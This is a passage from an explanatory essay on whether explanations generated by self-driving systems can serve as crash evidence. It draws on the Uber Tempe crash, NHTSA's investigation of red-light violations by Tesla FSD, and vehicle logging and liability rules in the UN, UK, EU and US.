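An explanation requested after the crash is also weak evidence. The company may have updated the software since then, so a different model might produce the explanation. The question may contain an assumption, as in "Why did you think the light was green?" If the explainer receives the whole recording, it can construct a reason from the collision itself, which the planner could not have used.

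Someone who asks a model the same question repeatedly can also present only the answer that suits them. If a model answers "the light was green" in 10% of runs, the chance of getting that answer at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An investigator should therefore ask for every answer, the wording of every question and the software version, and be suspicious of a single printed answer.

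Running the driving model again is more useful than prompting it for an explanation. If the car saved the model's inputs, software version and random seed, an engineer can try to reproduce the original trajectory. Once the replay matches, the engineer can apply the counterfactual tests that researchers have used on driving VLAs, such as replacing "the light is green" with "the light is red" while leaving the images unchanged. If the new path stops at the line, the false text probably contributed to the violation. If the path still crosses the line, the cause more likely lies in how the model processed the images or the car's motion. The engineer should repeat the test with several seeds and with rewordings that keep the meaning the same, since a single changed path could be due to chance.

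### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

In the 2018 Tempe crash that Gilpin simulated, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The case shows how much investigators can learn from logs without any explanation in words. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019.

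Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the findings presented to the board. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its classification of her several times.

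According to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system reset its tracking each time it changed the label. A car works out where something is heading from its past positions, so without that history, the software did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path.

According to the same summary, with 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to swerve around an obstacle it treated as stationary. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan, which had not allowed for movement. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually, and it alerted the safety driver about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

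Suppose the car had also written a reason for each plan. At 1.5 seconds, it might have written "moving over for a stationary object," and a moment later "slowing for a cyclist." Each reason could have been faithful to its plan, but neither would have described a woman pushing a bicycle. If Uber had kept only the second sentence, the crash would have looked like an ordinary late reaction to a cyclist, with no sign of the earlier labels. A full series of time-stamped sentences would have shown that the labels kept changing, but the log of labels already recorded this directly.

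The stored data could also show how revised software would have handled the same situation, which no explanation can. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, the *Inquirer* reported. Outsiders can check such a claim only if someone has kept the sensor data to run through the new software.

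Even a perfect explanation of the car's behavior would have left out the safety driver's part in causing the crash. Video from inside the car showed her looking down toward the center console, where she had placed her phone.

### Tesla, red lights and the signal on the display

A current investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is closer to the running example. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reported incidents, some of which involve driving into oncoming lanes.

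In six of the crashes Tesla reported, a car with FSD engaged ran a red light at a junction and collided with another vehicle. Four caused injuries. Some of the cars had apparently stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, according to the agency.

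Another 18 complaints and one media report alleged that a car set off while the light was still red, never came to a full stop, or did not correctly recognize the signal and show it on the display. NHTSA does not count the three allegations separately, so the number of drivers who complained about a wrong color on the display is unknown. Some also complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

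If the car's display and planner share the same perception data, a green symbol on the display at a red light suggests that the system misread the light, while a red symbol in a car that drives on suggests a fault after perception. A driver's complaint may also offer an explanation, but the driver could not inspect the software. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* quotes a driver from Houston who reported that the system "is not recognizing traffic signals" and therefore runs red lights and stops at green ones. The driver could observe this behavior but had to infer its cause, and a mix-up between the signals of two lanes could produce the same behavior.

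NHTSA's later questions to Tesla go to the underlying records. In December 2025 the agency sent an eleven-part letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), by which time it was counting 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. For each crash, it asked for a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. The requested items come close to the five records in the example:

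| Record in the example | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Camera frames | Video, and an assessment of whether the perception was accurate |
| Signal state from perception | The classification of signals and their states, and any conflict with map data |
| State used by the planner | No separate item |
| Explanation | How the car indicated signal states and planned responses to the driver, and recordings of the center display |
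| Trajectory | The planned movement and target lane, and when the car stopped or set off |

In the letter, NHTSA defines the alleged defect to include indications to the driver that are not accurate, conspicuous and timely. It also asks about "conflicts between system indications and planned driving responses." These are mismatches between the stated and planned maneuver, and they can occur even when the car doesn't explain itself in sentences. If a car displayed "stopping for the red light" while its planner was about to drive on, NHTSA could apparently treat the display as part of the defect.

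Collecting these records has been slow. In January 2026, Tesla told the agency that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, and that it could then process about 10 incidents a week (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). At that rate, 80 incidents would take eight weeks. Tesla asked for more time again in February (Electrek, 2026), and another NHTSA memo, dated March 4, 2026, moved the deadline for Tesla's tests and software changes to April 13.

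For some incidents, the agreed data may not exist. In a third NHTSA memo, dated March 20, 2026, Tesla promised "a detailed narrative response" wherever the data were not available. The memo does not give the number of such incidents. A narrative written months later by the company under investigation has much the same weakness as a generated explanation without logs, but Tesla can be held accountable for what it writes. NHTSA's letter warns of civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for answers that are incomplete, inaccurate or late.

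The investigation seems to have been unresolved in the fall of 2026. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026), from October, lists it among the agency's actions and mentions no recall, closure or move to the next stage, an engineering analysis. A separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility has reached that stage, and reporters can easily confuse the two.

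Neither the Tempe case nor the Tesla case depended on a generated explanation of the car's behavior. The NTSB worked from logs and video in the Tempe case, and the complaints to NHTSA in the Tesla case concern signal symbols and missing warnings.

Tesla's newest display could make such evidence harder to interpret. The November 2026 release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe a "real-time generative driving visualization" that shows the driver what FSD is planning and replaces "all of the explicit model signals". Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that the picture comes from the same model that steers the car. If the picture shows a green light, an investigator will have to ask whether the planner acted on green or the model just drew a plausible junction. Sharing a model makes the picture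 more likely to match the plan, but a driving VLA also produces its text and path from one model, and those can disagree. The release notes do not state whether the car still logs a separate signal state.

### What the rules require a car to record

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires a data storage system that logs events such as activation, deactivation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency maneuvers and detected collisions. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second. For some events, the car must also log a reason, recorded as a category such as "planned event" or "system failure" rather than as a sentence.

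Such a log would show whether the car or the person was driving, but it would be of little help in explaining why a car ran a red light. The regulation does not require the car to log the color of a signal, partly because cars on such roads seldom encounter one. The log also records time only to the second, so a planner that updates ten times a second makes ten plans under the same timestamp.

A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems is meant to cover ordinary streets. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to make a structured argument that the system is safe, store data in the car, and monitor and report safety problems once the cars are on the road. A manufacturer could use reasoning text in that monitoring, but the draft does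 not appear to require the text.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offense for the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold information relevant to safety. The offense is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

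The duty falls on companies and their managers, so a false message from the car to a passenger, such as "the light was green" at a red light, isn't by itself the offense. But a company might commit the offense if it gave the authorities that explanation for a crash when its own logs showed that the planner had used "red." Leaving out reasoning text that pointed to a known fault could also count as withholding safety information. No court seems to have decided such a case yet.

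In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, including fatal ones in which a driver assistance system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Lambert describes an August 2026 crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed the driver of an oncoming car. The police said the Tesla driver had lost control, but Tesla's report to NHTSA marked the system "Verified Engaged."

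That entry is important, but it covers the half minute before the crash and does not establish that the system caused the car to leave its lane. The public also can't read the parts of the report that Tesla had redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same obstacle in three other cases.

The quality of the reports depends on the company's data collection. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency planned to check whether any reports were still missing and whether those it had received contained "all of the required and available data." The reporting form has no field for an explanation generated by the car.

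The EU AI Act applies to vehicles mostly indirectly. It exempts AI safety components of type-approved vehicles from most of its detailed duties for high-risk AI, which include automatic logging and information for users. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. The Act's right to an explanation of certain individual decisions covers listed uses such as credit and employment, and would not entitle a passenger to know why a car ran a red light. A chatbot in the car that has no safety function could fall under the Act's general transparency rules, which would require it to make clear that it is an AI but would not require its explanations to be accurate.

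EU vehicle law requires automated vehicles to carry event data recorders. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, may matter more to someone injured in a crash. If the injured person has a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include stored reasoning text. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. However, the directive does not require manufacturers to store reasoning text, and one that never stored any would have none to disclose.

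None of these rules expressly requires a car to explain itself, keep the explanations it generates, or make them accurate. The closest thing to an accuracy requirement for what a car displays is that NHTSA treats misleading indications as a possible defect, whether they are symbols, warnings, or sentences.

### A lead for investigators

The case for logging reasoning text is strongest for driving VLAs whose text influences the path. In Alpamayo 1.5, a false sentence can slow the car or make it hit a pedestrian. The sentence is then one of the causes of the crash, and discarding it would be like discarding a faulty sensor reading. The car should store the exact text the planner received, because a version cleaned up for the passenger might lack the words that changed the path.

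Logged text can also help investigators decide where to look. If the text for a run red light is "continuing because the left-turn light is green," an engineer knows to check which signal the software assigned to the lane. A fleet operator could then search for every trip in which the text mentions a green light but the camera frames show red. A poor search can leave a lot of work, as with Tesla's 8,313 records. Even this search would miss cases where the planner drives on without any text about the light, and a model such as Alpamayo 2 Edge generates text only when needed.

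Even a false explanation can help investigators if they have other records to check it against. A mention of a nonexistent cyclist may show that the perception system detected one, and a conflict between the explanation and the car's trajectory marks a moment worth reviewing.

Treating the explanation as testimony requires much stronger assumptions about its source. A human witness perceived the event, remembers it, and can face questions about it and penalties for lying. An explainer that answers a lawyer's question generates new text from whatever input it receives. It may never have had access to the planner's decision, and rewording the question can change its answer. Its training also favors explanations that an onlooker would find sensible, which is a problem when nobody can check whether they are true.

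The US federal rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside the court, covers statements by people, so a machine's output generally falls outside it. Whoever presents the output must show that it is authentic, for example with evidence that the process produces accurate results. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony. A car's explanation would have trouble meeting that standard as proof of why the car did not stop, because its developers have no published error rates for such cases.

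The danger is greatest when two vehicles collide at a junction and both sides claim to have had a green light. A fluent explanation from the car could look like a neutral third party's account, but the car's manufacturer has a stake in the outcome. An explainer that picks whatever color fits the maneuver will also output "the light was green" every time the car drives on. In the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to agree with a chatbot even when it was wrong, and jurors may react the same way.

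An investigator can check a car's explanation by splitting it into claims and looking for a separate record of each. "I continued because the light was green" claims that the car continued, that the light was green, and that the green light was the reason it continued. Wheel speeds can confirm that the car continued, and camera frames or the junction's signal controller can establish the color. Establishing the cause requires the planner's record or a successful replay. If neither exists, the investigator should report that the cause is unknown, even if the car's log contains an explanation.
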